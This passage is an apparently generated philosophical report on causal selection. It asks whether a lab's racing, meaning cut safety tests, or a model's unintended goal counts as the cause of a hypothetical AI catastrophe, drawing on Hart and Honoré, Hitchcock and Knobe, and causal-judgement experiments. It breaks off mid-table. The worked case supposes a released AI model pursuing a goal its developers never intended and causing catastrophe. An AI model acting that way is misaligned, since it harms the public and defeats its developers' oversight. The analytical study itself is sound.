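# Racing or misalignment as the cause of an AI catastrophe: statistical and prescriptive norms in choosing between them

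## The choice to be made and two meanings of "normal"

Most disasters depend on several factors, each of them necessary, but people still tend to call one of them "the cause". Philosophers and psychologists call this causal selection. The other necessary factors are then treated as mere conditions. Which factor people pick depends a good deal on what they count as normal, and "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two meanings can lead to different answers about the same event, including a catastrophe in which a developer rushed out an AI product that turned out to have goals of its own.

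### The worked case

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which both factors are present. Lab A has planned twelve weeks of safety testing before it releases a new AI model. It learns that a rival is about to release, so it cuts the testing to three weeks and releases the model. The model already has a goal that nobody at Lab A intended. Lab A doesn't find this goal in three weeks of testing, but it would have found it in the full twelve and held the model back. Once released, the model pursues its goal and a catastrophe follows.

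In this report, racing means cutting short planned safety work to release a system sooner because a rival may get ahead. A lab that merely works fast is not racing, and neither is a lab that never planned more than three weeks of tests. Misalignment means an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Both definitions are close to the usage in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, which describes race dynamics as pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing.

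With C for the catastrophe, R for racing and M for misalignment, the case comes down to one line:

C = R and M

Each letter stands for something that either happened (1) or did not (0). The line is a structural equation, which, unlike an ordinary equation, has a direction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Metaphysics of Causation* explains, the factors on the right influence the one on the left and not the reverse, so many writers use ":=" instead of "=". To find what would have happened without some factor, we set that factor to 0, leave the other unchanged and work out the result.

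Without racing, R is 0 and M is still 1. Lab A runs its twelve weeks of tests, finds the unintended goal and does not release the model, so C is 0. With racing but no misalignment, R is 1 and M is 0. Lab A releases the model after three weeks, but the model has no unintended goal to pursue, so C is again 0. A catastrophe occurs only when R and M are both 1. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025), a paper on how people judge causes, calls this structure conjunctive, as opposed to disjunctive, where any single factor would be enough.

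This structure depends on two stipulations. The first is that the full tests would have found the goal. If twelve weeks of testing would have missed it too, the catastrophe would have happened with or without the racing, and R would drop out of the equation. The second is that racing did not produce the misalignment, since the goal was in the AI before anyone at Lab A heard about the rival. R and M are therefore both exogenous, meaning that the causal model has no equation for either, so changing R does not change M.

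In a real case, a lab in a hurry might rush its training as well as its tests, and the rushed training might produce the bad goal. Similarly, Grey and Segerie write that systemic pressures can worsen misalignment by encouraging rushed deployment. Racing would then be a cause of misalignment, and preventing it might prevent the misalignment too. The worked case excludes this possibility so that the two factors can be compared on equal terms.

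### Why anyone picks one

The standard illustration of causal selection is a fire that starts when a spark lands on dry wood. The fire needed both the spark and the oxygen in the air, yet people call the spark the cause and the oxygen a mere condition. The structure of the event cannot explain this, because the spark and the oxygen have the same place in it. Likewise, the structure of "R and M" cannot single out either factor, because "R and M" means the same as "M and R". Something other than structure must make one factor stand out.

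One response is that the choice has no philosophical basis. John Stuart Mill held in the nineteenth century that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that, philosophically speaking, nobody has a right to call just one of them the cause. In his example, a man slips while climbing a ladder and dies from the fall. People say the slip killed him and don't mention his weight, though his weight was just as necessary. On Mill's view, the cause of the catastrophe in the worked example is racing and misalignment together, along with the electricity in the data centre and every other necessary condition.

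In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) reached a similar position by a different argument. He proposed that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and that whatever an event depends on in this way is one of its causes. By this test, racing and misalignment are both causes. (Lewis limited his analysis to events, and an unintended goal is more of a standing state, but he did not think that only events can be causes.) He acknowledged that people then single out some causes over others, and wrote that they may choose the abnormal ones, those under human control, those they deem good or bad, or just those they want to talk about. He called these habits "principles of invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about them.

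There is a serious argument for the refusal. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee use "egalitarianism" for the view that the ordinary concept of a cause does not select among causes, and they point out that such a concept keeps what happened separate from what anyone thinks of it. Suppose that a rule requiring twelve weeks of tests had lapsed the night before Lab A's release. Lab A would have made the same decision, the model would have done the same things, and the same people would have suffered. It would be odd if the lapse of the rule had changed the cause of the harm. Similarly, a court may want to establish what harm a negligent act did before it asks whether the defendant is legally culpable.

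An egalitarian still has to explain why people talk as if they were selecting among causes, and Bebb and Beebee describe two defences. The first is that people who deny that the oxygen caused the fire are mistaken, because the psychological mechanism behind their denial is defective. The second is that people leave the oxygen out only because everybody already knows about it. Bebb and Beebee think the existing experiments do not settle whether either defence succeeds.

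Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe (2009) take the other side in *Cause and Norm*. They accept that the needed factors are equal in the structure of an event, but deny that this equality should extend to claims about what actually caused what. Someone who already knows that C = R and M can work out every "what if" in the worked case, so a notion of cause that only listed R and M again would add nothing. On their account, the notion is useful because it is selective and directs attention to the factor most worth changing.

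Mill and Lewis are right that nothing in the equation favours racing or misalignment. But the dispute matters less in the worked case than it might seem, because even an investigator who agrees with them has to write a summary and recommend something. Readers of the summary will conclude that one of the two was the main problem.

### Three kinds of norm

A statistical norm is what usually happens in a stated group of cases, called the reference class. If yesterday was colder than the norm for the time of year, the temperature was unusual, but nobody did anything wrong. Whether something counts as normal can depend on the reference class. Bebb and Beebee retell a philosophers' story about scientists on Venus who watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. On their planet, lightning is common and oxygen is not. The forest rangers on Earth blame the lightning, but philosophers often claim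 that the Venusians would blame the oxygen. Similarly, Lab A's short tests might be unremarkable among AI releases made with a rival close behind, but very unusual among releases of new aircraft.

A prescriptive norm is a standard for what ought to happen, set by morality, law, an institution's rules or a promise. Many academic audiences have a norm against interrupting a speaker, and it remains a norm even when people break it. Some prescriptive norms carry more weight than others. Hitchcock and Knobe note that breaking an institution's policy is often not wrong in itself, although people may have a moral duty to follow a just policy that serves some social good.

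Another norm, that of proper functioning, concerns how an artefact or organ is supposed to work. For example, a kettle should switch itself off when the water boils. Hitchcock and Knobe count this as a kind of prescriptive norm because it concerns how things should go, not how often they do. But it can be broken without anyone being at fault. If a wire in a machine comes loose and touches a battery that the design keeps it away from, something has gone wrong, but it would be silly to blame the wire.

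The statistical and prescriptive norms usually agree, because most people follow most rules, but they differ when most people break a rule. Hitchcock and Knobe use the example of a philosophy department where the receptionist keeps a stock of pens. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors must buy their own. The professors take them anyway, despite repeated e-mails. A professor who takes a pen is therefore following the statistical norm for professors there but violating the prescriptive one, so calling his behaviour "abnormal" is ambiguous unless we say which sense we mean.

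### The puzzle

Lab A may be in the professor's position. Suppose that AI developers usually cut planned tests when a rival draws near, and that few models have a dangerous unintended goal. The racing is then statistically normal, like the oxygen, and the misalignment is unusual, like the spark. There is also a practical argument for citing the rarer factor. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) imagines a speaker who wants to help a listener influence whether similar events happen, but who doesn't know what decisions the listener faces. If a house fire needed two factors together, the speaker should cite the statistically less common one. If either factor alone would have been enough, the speaker should cite the more common one. The worked case needs both factors, so under these suppositions the speaker should cite the misalignment.

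Suppose instead that cutting the tests broke a rule, whether a law, a published commitment or Lab A's own policy. The rule still applies even though every other lab breaks it too. The racing is therefore abnormal by the standard of what developers ought to do, and it may be the factor that stands out.

Prescriptive norms may not single out racing as the cause, because misalignment may break one too. A model that pursues a goal nobody intended seems to violate a norm of proper functioning. However, Grey and Segerie describe misaligned systems as working exactly as programmed while pursuing something other than what people wanted, so whether such a system malfunctions depends on whether its proper function comes from its programming or from its makers' purposes. If it comes from their purposes, both racing and misalignment break a prescriptive norm, and choosing between them requires deciding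 whether a lab's breach of a safety rule counts for more than a defect in its product. Ways of deciding are offered by Hart and Honoré, legal theorists whose test looks for the abnormal condition, and by Hitchcock and Knobe, who combine statistical and prescriptive norms into one overall judgement of normality.

Factors other than norms also influence the choice. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* reports, in its summary of the psychological research, that people tend to pick actions over omissions and, in some causal structures, later events over earlier ones. The timing slightly favours racing, which came after the model had acquired its goal. The preference for actions is harder to apply, because Lab A's conduct included both an action, its decision, and an omission, the nine weeks of tests it didn't run.

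### What hangs on the answer

The choice between racing and misalignment matters less in law than one might expect, at least at the first step. Anglo-American courts first ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and Lab A's racing meets that test. According to the entry *Causation in the Law* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several factors were each necessary and only together sufficient, a defendant who supplied one of them is commonly liable in full. Lab A therefore could not escape liability merely by pointing to the misalignment.

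Choosing among causes matters more later in the legal analysis. Courts also require a "proximate" cause, a looser standard that can exclude harms that came about in a freakish way or by coincidence. When they divide liability among several parties, they may weigh the strength of each party's causal connection as well as its fault. Suppose Lab A had bought the model from a supplier and only tested and released it. The supplier would emphasize the nine missing weeks, while Lab A would emphasize the model's goal.

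The choice also affects what people fix. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a student who has failed a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought is useful to her. In the worked case, imagining no racing and imagining no misalignment are both useful, which makes the choice harder. Those who call racing the cause will look to minimum testing periods, or to agreements that stop one lab from gaining by another's caution. Those who call misalignment the cause will fund training methods and better ways of detecting bad goals. Either fix would have prevented this catastrophe, but they protect against different future ones. A fixed testing period also catches faults that have nothing to do with goals, while a better training method also protects the public from a lab that ignores the testing rules.

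Finally, someone has to classify the event. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, in order to find where intervention would help most. Their three categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They list race dynamics separately, among the "risk amplifiers" that make risks of every category more likely and more severe. They also say that the categories overlap and that most real risks will combine several factors. Even so, the worked case would most naturally be classified as misalignment, with racing as a circumstance that made it worse. A regulator who later counted catastrophes by category would then have no record of racing's part in it.

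## Applying Hart and Honoré's test of the abnormal condition

British judges often said that picking out the cause of an accident was a matter of common sense, but they seldom explained what that involved. In *Causation in the Law* (1959; second edition 1985), the legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to state the principles behind it and to show that court decisions fitted them. Summers (2018) points out in *Commonsense causation in the law* that they relied on their own sense of how people talk and ran no experiments.

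Hart and Honoré's basic idea is that a cause interferes with what would normally have happened. They count a condition as abnormal if it is not part of the usual state or working of the thing under inquiry. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, gives the example of a car whose brakes fail. The crash would not have happened with the engine off, but the engine also runs on every safe journey, so the brake failure explains the crash and the running engine doesn't. In Hart and Honoré's phrase, what is abnormal "makes the difference" between the accident and things going on as usual.

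An abnormal condition can be a standing state or an omission as well as an event. Hart and Honoré accepted that a lack of rain can cause a crop to fail and that ice on the road can cause an accident, so an unintended goal can qualify even though it is a standing state. One of their examples of an omission is a man who catches cold because he failed to wrap up. The test therefore applies equally whether we describe Lab A's racing as a decision to release or as a failure to run nine weeks of tests.

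### Context and custom

What is normal depends on the context. Oxygen is a mere condition of an ordinary house fire. But Hart and Honoré thought that if a fire broke out in a laboratory where the staff took special precautions to keep oxygen out, one might well call the oxygen the cause, although it plays the same part in the burning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames this as a question of whether the room was "supposed to be" oxygen-free. That phrase could refer to how the staff usually keep the room or to how the rules require them to keep it. In this example the usual practice and the rules agree, so the example can't show which of them matters.

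Hart and Honoré added that what counts as normal is very often an "artefact of human habit, custom, or convention". Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, illustrates their view with hurricanes. If a hurricane strikes a region that has never had one, people will say it caused the damage. In a region where hurricanes are frequent, people are more likely to blame the inhabitants' failure to strengthen their houses.

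The same event can also have different causes for different people. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a drought in India leads to a famine. A peasant names the drought as the cause. The World Food authority names the government's failure to build up reserves and treats the drought as a mere condition. As Lipton explains it, the peasant regards the government's policy as part of the normal state of affairs, while the authority sees that the policy sets India apart from most other countries.

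Dray notices that the agency and the peasant disagree on two points. The agency rejects the government's past behaviour as the standard for judging it. It also treats the drought as normal, because droughts happen often enough that a government ought to prepare for them. Dray describes the agency's standard as what governments do in such circumstances, "or even what they ought to do", and concludes that choosing a standard of normality involves a value judgement.

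He finds the same thing in a dispute between two historians of the Second World War. A.J.P. Taylor held that Hitler's pre-war policies were aggressive but normal for a country that was potentially the strongest in Europe. The abnormal factor, Taylor thought, was the other powers' failure either to keep Germany weak or to help it regain its natural place. Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler was far more aggressive than his predecessors. Taylor was comparing Hitler with several centuries of great powers, while Trevor-Roper was using a much shorter period in which he thought states had held themselves to higher standards. A defender of Lab A could argue, like Taylor, that competing labs have always rushed, so the abnormal factor must be something else.

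### The worked case in two contexts

Within the AI industry, we take the thing under inquiry to be a lab's release of a model when a rival is close behind. Suppose again that such labs usually cut their planned tests and that few models have a dangerous unintended goal. We compare the catastrophe with a typical release of this kind. Both involve racing, but only the catastrophe involves misalignment. Under the test, misalignment is therefore the cause, and racing is a mere condition, like the running engine.

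Even within the industry, this answer depends on how we describe what we are investigating. If we ask about Lab A's releases in particular, and Lab A had always completed its tests in the past, then racing is abnormal as well.

Suppose a regulator also licenses medicines and aircraft, whose makers nearly always finish their planned tests. Lab A's release was unusual compared with that wider class of products. The regulator may also expect some models to turn out to have bad goals, as the agency expects droughts, which is one reason for testing them. For this regulator, racing is then the cause of the catastrophe and misalignment is only a condition.

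The regulator needs both of these views to reach that verdict. If it finds the racing abnormal but also regards a misaligned model as a freak occurrence, both factors pass the test. Hart and Honoré also held that an abnormal event can break the causal connection if it happens after the act, but an abnormal state that already exists does not. Suppose a careless driver runs a man over, and a falling tree kills the man on the way to hospital. The driver did not cause his death. But if the tree had hit the man just before the collision, injuring him so badly that the collision killed him, the driver would have caused his death.

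Lab A's model had its goal before the lab cut the tests, so the goal, however rare, doesn't stop racing from being a cause. Read strictly, the rule might even exclude misalignment as a cause, because racing came after the goal, was independent of it and was abnormal in the regulator's view. I would not put much weight on that result, since the model's own behaviour after its release came later still.

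### Voluntary human action

Hart and Honoré's other main principle gives special weight to voluntary human acts. In their example, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are about to go out, another man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the second man caused the forest fire and the smoker did not. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would have called the smoker the cause. Summers reports that when psychologists later tested versions of this story, participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to wind that did the same.

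This seems to favour racing, which was a human decision. But the act that displaces other causes has to be "free deliberate and informed", and racing does not meet these conditions well. In 1959 Hart and Honoré also required that the person intend the consequence that followed, and Lab A intended to keep up with its rival, not to cause a catastrophe. They withdrew this requirement in 1985, calling it a mistake, and asked only that the person treat the existing situation as an opportunity for what he then does. Racing still falls short because Lab A did not know about the model's goal, so it could not have taken advantage of it the way the man with the petrol took advantage of the flames.

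How free Lab A was is also debatable. Someone who acts under a threat, or who has only one real choice, does not act voluntarily in Hart and Honoré's sense. Dray argues that this too calls for a value judgement, because we have to decide whether the threat was serious enough to excuse the act. He cites the historian N.A. Graebner, who blamed the Mexican War of 1846 entirely on the United States. Graebner argued that the Americans could have increased the pressure, moderated their demands or let matters drift, while Mexico could only fight or give in, and national honour ruled out giving in. To accept this argument, we have to agree that national honour was worth a war.

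Lab A could have released second. Whether that was a real choice depends on what it would have lost by doing so and how we weigh that loss against the danger to the public. The lab has a weak excuse if it stood to lose some customers, and a better one if it had good reason to think its rival's model was more dangerous. Summers found no studies of how constraint affects ordinary people's choice of cause, so we don't yet have experimental evidence of how they would treat such pressure.

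Once released, the model takes advantage of a situation that Lab A created, much as the man with the petrol took advantage of one that someone else had created. If the model's behaviour counted as a voluntary act, it could displace racing as the cause. But Hart and Honoré wrote the principle for human beings, and the law they were describing treats machines differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who kills with a spring-gun has killed directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. Only another human being's action can make the killing indirect. If the model is a mechanism in this sense, its behaviour doesn't come between Lab A and the harm.

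In his 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Honoré accepts that animals, vehicles and fires can be causes in law, but says that only people and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible. A court could therefore call the model's behaviour a cause and still have to decide who is legally responsible for it.

Suppose we treated the model as an agent anyway. Hart and Honoré's principle about voluntary action has an exception for someone who creates an opportunity that he knows others commonly exploit. If I leave my car unlocked in a city where car theft is common, my carelessness is still a cause of the theft. Whether the exception covers Lab A depends on how commonly models exploit a lack of testing, and we have supposed that few have dangerous goals. The principle therefore does not settle the choice.

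### Stapleton's objection

The regulator reached its verdict by comparing Lab A with makers of other products. Suppose instead that it oversees only AI labs and can't make that comparison. Suppose also that the law requires twelve weeks of tests and every lab breaks it. Racing is then illegal but usual. If "normal" means usual, racing is a mere condition under Hart and Honoré's test, rather than a cause.

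In a passage that Summers quotes, the legal scholar Jane Stapleton objected to the test, writing that many legal inquiries concern "departures not from normality, but from the mandated course of events". The law needs to call a breach a cause even when such breaches are common, and she thought Hart and Honoré's theory had difficulty allowing for this.

Stapleton's *Choosing what we mean by "causation" in the law* gives the example of a gardener who agrees by contract to give a plant two litres of water a day. He gives it none, although he easily could have, and the plant dies. When the owner sues, the contract determines the relevant factor, which is the gardener's failure to provide the two litres. The court then imagines that he had provided them. The breach was necessary for the plant's death if the plant would then have flourished, but not if it would have died in the same way at the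 same time. This reasoning doesn't depend on how often gardeners forget to water plants. But if most of them did forget, a test based on unusual conditions would treat this gardener's neglect as normal.

The same procedure works for Lab A. The relevant factor is its failure to run the nine weeks of tests that the law required, and that breach was necessary for the catastrophe, whatever the other labs were doing.

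This is a strong objection to using the test in court, but it doesn't show that racing was the cause and misalignment a mere condition. Stapleton wants lawyers to use "causation" only for whether a factor was involved in an outcome, and to treat narrower questions such as explanation and blame separately. Racing and misalignment were both involved, so her argument removes a bad reason for dismissing racing but gives no reason to choose it over misalignment.

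### Summers's reply

Summers accepts Stapleton's criticism of the original theory and revises the theory to meet it. He relies on experiments, most of them carried out after Hart and Honoré's second edition, which indicate that prescriptive norms as well as statistical ones affect what people choose as the cause. For example, in a version of the pen story, participants said that the professor caused a shortage of pens and that the assistant did not. Other studies found that people cite an omission as a cause only when it violates a norm.

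If this is right, Stapleton's cases don't show that judges have abandoned common sense. A judge who names a widespread breach as the cause may be doing what most people would do. On the revised test, racing is abnormal whenever it breaks a rule, even if every lab breaks the same rule.

In the worked case, however, this reply lets both racing and misalignment pass the test, because misalignment is still statistically abnormal. Summers offers no way of ranking a rare condition against a common breach of a norm. He suggests that judges could instead say openly which kind of norm they are relying on. An investigator of the catastrophe could do the same, but would still have to choose the norm.

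Summers also warns that people may sometimes blame someone first and pick the cause to match. Hart and Honoré accepted that the cause is often something reprehensible, but denied that people select it merely for that reason. Summers thought in 2018 that the evidence was too unsettled to decide the matter. This matters for Lab A because if we called racing the cause on the ground that the lab was to blame, we could not then use that finding to establish its blame.

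### Did Hart and Honoré already allow for this?

Hart and Honoré's text does not clearly support Summers's claim that they considered only what was unusual. They described an omission as a failure to act in some way "expected or required by the norm", and a person can be required to do something that hardly anyone does. Dray evidently thought their famine example could involve what governments ought to do. On this reading, if a rule required the missing nine weeks, their omission was already abnormal under the original test.

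Hart and Honoré's remark about custom makes leaving out a precaution abnormal only where people customarily take it. If every lab cuts its tests, then cutting tests is the custom, and by the same reasoning it is normal. The remark works well for rules that most people follow, but it is less help with Stapleton's objection, which concerns rules that most people break. "Convention" might cover a standard that people expect of one another even while breaking it, but that reply would depend heavily on one word.

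I think Hart and Honoré left room for prescriptive norms, especially in what they wrote about omissions, but did not work out what happens when everybody omits the same thing. Summers's revision is needed for that case.

### Lipton's criticisms

Lipton's more basic complaint is that a cause need not be abnormal. It is normal for old people to die, and many die of pneumonia, yet pneumonia can still be the cause of a particular death. Similarly, the drought and the lack of reserves would each help explain the famine even if both were normal.

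In his view, the peasant and the agency are answering different questions. The peasant cites the drought to explain why there was a famine this year rather than in years without a drought, while the agency cites the lack of reserves to explain why there was a famine in India rather than in countries that had reserves. They could agree completely about what is normal and still name different causes.

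We can divide the worked case in the same way. Misalignment is the answer if we ask why this rushed release ended in catastrophe when other rushed releases did not, and racing is the answer if we ask why this model caused a catastrophe when a similar, fully tested model did not. This seems to me to explain better how both answers can be reasonable, though Lipton admits that it does not explain why people choose one contrast over another.

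Lipton also requires a cause to make the outcome significantly more likely. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows down and later collides with a lorry at a junction. Without the speeding he would have reached the junction at a different moment and missed the lorry, but the speeding didn't make such a collision any more likely, so it wasn't a cause. Racing meets Lipton's requirement because it allowed the release of a dangerous model, rather than merely changing the release date.

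Whether misalignment passes this requirement depends on whether racing is normal. To judge how much a factor raised the likelihood of an outcome, Lipton holds fixed everything that happened before it, then usually adds only those independent later events that "we consider normal". The model already had its goal when Lab A cut its tests, so racing made a catastrophe much more likely. For misalignment, we start earlier, when the model acquired the goal. If cutting tests is normal, we include it among the later events, and the goal also made a catastrophe much more likely. If cutting tests is abnormal, we leave it out and assume the full twelve weeks of testing, in which Lab A would have found the goal and held the model back. The goal then made hardly any difference to the likelihood, and misalignment is a mere condition. Lipton set out to do without Hart and Honoré's requirement of abnormality,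 but to apply his account to this case we still have to decide whether "normal" means what labs usually do or what they ought to do.

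## Applying Hitchcock and Knobe's theory, and the experiments that separate the two norms

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people merge what usually happens and what ought to happen into a single judgement of how normal an event is, and that this judgement influences which of the necessary factors they call the cause. They therefore do not ask anyone to choose between the two norms. Their evidence comes from short invented stories. In several of these, as in the worked case, the outcome needed two factors together, but in most of them only one of the two breaks a norm.

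### From imagining an alternative to naming a cause

When people imagine how things could have gone differently, they readily replace something abnormal with something more normal, but they seldom do the reverse. Hitchcock and Knobe give the example of a journal reviewer who rejects a philosophy paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The paper's authors will at once think about what would have happened with a more ordinary reviewer, but not about what would have happened if the reviewer had written a catchy pop song about their paper.

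Psychologists had already found evidence of this tendency. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Hitchcock and Knobe describe, a Mr Jones dies on his way home from work when a teenager on drugs drives a truck through a red light. Some participants read that Jones had left work early that day, and others that he had taken a scenic route. They then completed a sentence beginning "if only". The first group tended to wish he had left at his regular time, and the second that he had gone the usual way.

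People then work out what would have followed from the more normal event. If the outcome would have been very different, they call the abnormal event a cause. If an event was normal, they may never imagine an alternative to it, so they don't call it a cause, even if the outcome depended on it just as much.

In the worked case, the more normal alternative to racing is the full twelve weeks of tests, and the more normal alternative to misalignment is a model with the goals its developers intended. Either change prevents the catastrophe, so the choice of cause depends on which alternative comes to mind more readily, and that depends on which factor is more abnormal.

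Hart and Honoré's test can't be used to choose between two factors when both count as abnormal. Hitchcock and Knobe treat normality as at least partly comparative, so one of those factors can still be more normal than the other. Suppose neither professors nor administrative assistants often took the receptionist's pens. It would be unusual for an assistant to take one, but still more normal than for a professor to, because only assistants have permission. People would therefore be unlikely to imagine the assistant leaving the pen where it was.

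If normality is comparative, the verdict on Lab A can change without any new fact about Lab A. For example, if researchers discovered that dangerous unintended goals were common in AI models, misalignment would be less unusual than people had thought, and racing would become a stronger candidate for the cause.

Hitchcock and Knobe think people may have come to use a single scale of normality because each kind of norm is a rough guide to the other. People often predict that others will do what is best, and they often assume that a common choice can't be very bad. So someone who hears that every lab cuts its tests may conclude that cutting tests is not so wrong. The frequency of racing would then make it seem more normal both statistically and prescriptively.

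However, Hitchcock and Knobe give no formula for combining the two kinds of norm, so their theory does not settle how abnormal an event is overall if it is common but against the rules. Anyone who applies the theory to Lab A has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

### The pen, drug and machine cases

Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, used the pen story to test whether moral judgements can affect causal ones. In the story, Professor Smith and an administrative assistant each take a pen from the receptionist's desk. Later that day, the receptionist needs to take down an important message and has no pens left.

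Each participant rated either "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Hitchcock and Knobe report mean ratings of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. (On a scale from −3 to +3 these would be +1.2 and −1.2, so the figure of +2.2 for the professor in one later account looks like a mistake.) Both groups typically took pens, so the rule against professors taking them explains the difference better than frequency does.

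But the professor is also to blame for the shortage, so participants may have been expressing blame. Hitchcock and Knobe therefore wrote two stories in which somebody or something breaks a norm but nobody is to blame for the outcome. They gave both to 3,422 people, including 327 who said they were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy.

In the drug story, an intern wants to give a patient a new drug for kidney problems and needs two signatures. The pharmacist checks that the drug is in stock and signs. The attending doctor knows that the drug can have dangerous side effects and that hospital policy forbids its use for kidney problems, but signs anyway. The patient recovers with no ill effects.

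Participants gave a mean rating of 3.9 to the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, and 2.5 to the same statement about the pharmacist's decision. Since 3.9 is just below the midpoint of the scale, participants on average did not agree that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, but they disagreed less strongly than they did about the pharmacist's.

In the machine story, a short circuit happens only if a black wire and a red wire touch a battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is supposed to stay elsewhere in the machine. One day both touch it. On average, participants rated the red wire 4.9 as the cause and the black wire 2.7.

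The philosophers showed the same pattern in both stories. Hitchcock and Knobe report the same two means for the philosophers in the drug and machine cases, 5.3 and 3.5, but a much larger test statistic in the machine case, so one pair of means may be a misprint.

In another story, about an omission, Lauren's job is to oil the machines in a factory, and Jane's is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave a mean rating of 3.34 to the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the same claim about Jane, although Jane hadn't oiled the machine either. Similarly, many people outside Lab A also didn't test its model for the missing nine weeks, but nobody would name them as causes of the catastrophe, because testing it wasn't their job.

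In *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues did not find the preference for naming actions rather than omissions when they asked people about a car crash. In their story, Greta has a green light, while Rachel isn't paying attention and drives through a red one. The mean rating for Rachel as one of the causes was 6.08 when the statement mentioned her turning left and 5.98 when it mentioned her not braking. The researchers caution that a sharper contrast between action and omission might produce a difference, but their result suggests that if Lab A's conduct broke a rule, it will not matter much whether we call it an action or an omission.

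The same researchers also tried to make people treat the two drivers equally. They used statements that called each driver only "one of the causes", and they first told some participants that many things caused the collision and that it would not have happened if Greta had behaved differently. This made no difference. Across all the versions, mean agreement was 5.96 for Rachel and 3.30 for Greta, although about 38% of those asked about Greta agreed at least slightly that she was one of the causes.

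In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues asked people to consider only the physics of the collision. Greta's mean rose to 4.62, still well below Rachel's 5.71. So an investigator who follows Mill and writes that the catastrophe needed both racing and misalignment should not expect readers to weigh the two equally.

### Why the pen result does not transfer directly

Lab A resembles Professor Smith if racing is common but against the rules. But misalignment is unlike the administrative assistant's action, which was both common and permissible. We have assumed that dangerous unintended goals are rare, and such a goal may also violate a norm of proper functioning.

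The assistant in the pen case would be most like a customer who installed Lab A's model after its release, as the terms of use allowed. The catastrophe might not have happened without customers, but the pen result suggests that people would name the racing as the cause rather than the customer's purchase. The result gives no reason to think they would choose the racing over the model's goal.

Misalignment is more like the red wire, but the other candidate cause in that story is a black wire that is where it should be. To match the worked case, the story would need a technician who skipped a required inspection that would have revealed the loose wire. People would then have to choose between two factors that each broke a norm.

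Clarke and colleagues studied both kinds of violation, but in separate experiments. In one version of the crash, the traffic light malfunctions and shows green to both drivers. Participants gave the malfunction a mean rating of 6.13 as one of the causes, compared with 4.24 for Rachel's driving into the intersection and 4.58 for her not stopping. The malfunctioning light scored about as high as the careless Rachel did in the earlier version. This is only weak evidence about how people would choose between a faulty light and a careless driver, because different people rated the two versions and nobody had to make that choice. Clarke and colleagues say it is not yet known whether norms for people's conduct influence causal judgements more than norms of proper functioning do.

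Traffic lights rarely malfunction, so participants may have chosen the light because the event was unusual. Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, separated malfunction from rarity. In their story, a vending machine in a university department has levers that dispense pencils and one that dispenses erasers. The eraser lever often malfunctions and also dispenses a broken pencil. In one version, Professor Smith, who is new and doesn't know about the fault, pulls this lever for an eraser and gets both. An assistant pulls a working lever for a pencil. Later a student needs a pencil for a test and can't get one.

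Participants asked which lever caused the problem tended to choose the faulty one, even though they thought the malfunction was likely and saw nothing morally wrong in the professor's pulling it. In another version, the professor and the assistant both pulled levers that worked properly, but the professor broke a rule by taking a pencil. Participants asked who caused the problem then tended to choose the professor, while those asked about the levers showed no such preference for his. Each norm therefore mainly affected judgements about the thing or person it applied to.

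The faulty lever is perhaps the closest match for a misaligned model in these experiments, because it gives its user what he asked for but also something unwanted. The result suggests that people could still see misalignment as abnormal even if it were common. However, participants knew what the lever was for. If a model's proper function comes only from its programming, as Grey and Segerie's description of misaligned systems might suggest, then misalignment is not a malfunction and the comparison fails.

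If misalignment is rare and a malfunction, while racing is common but against the rules, Hitchcock and Knobe's theory favours misalignment as the cause unless breaking the rules counts for considerably more than malfunctioning. People are unlikely to agree on how much it counts. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion rights made different causal judgements about acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus. People who think it reckless to release a model early and people who think the competition justifies it might similarly disagree about the cause of the catastrophe while agreeing on every other fact about it.

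### What others usually do and what Lab A usually does

So far, "common" has meant common among AI labs. But we can also ask whether Lab A itself usually cuts its tests. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, argue that earlier researchers had not separated these two questions. They imagine a philosophy department where 90% of the professors almost never smoke during seminar breaks and the other 10% almost always do. When one of the smokers lights up, smoking is unusual for the group but usual for her. I will call these two standards group-level (their term is "population-level") and agent-level.

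The original pen story gave information only about the groups, and both groups took pens. Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby (2009) changed the story so that professors still typically took pens but assistants typically did not. Sytsma and colleagues report that Roxborough and Cumby expected this to make people more willing to call the assistant the cause, but ratings of the assistant did not differ significantly from those in Knobe and Fraser's experiment. Roxborough and Cumby then compared ratings of the professor, which did differ significantly, and concluded that statistical norms do matter.

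Sytsma and colleagues did not trust this conclusion. Roxborough and Cumby had chosen the comparison after seeing their results, and the participants were students in two different countries. One of the samples contained only 18 people. Sytsma and colleagues therefore ran six studies of their own:

| Study | Participants | What differed between versions of the story | Effect on ratings of who caused the problem |
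|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | How often each group takes pens | No significant effect |
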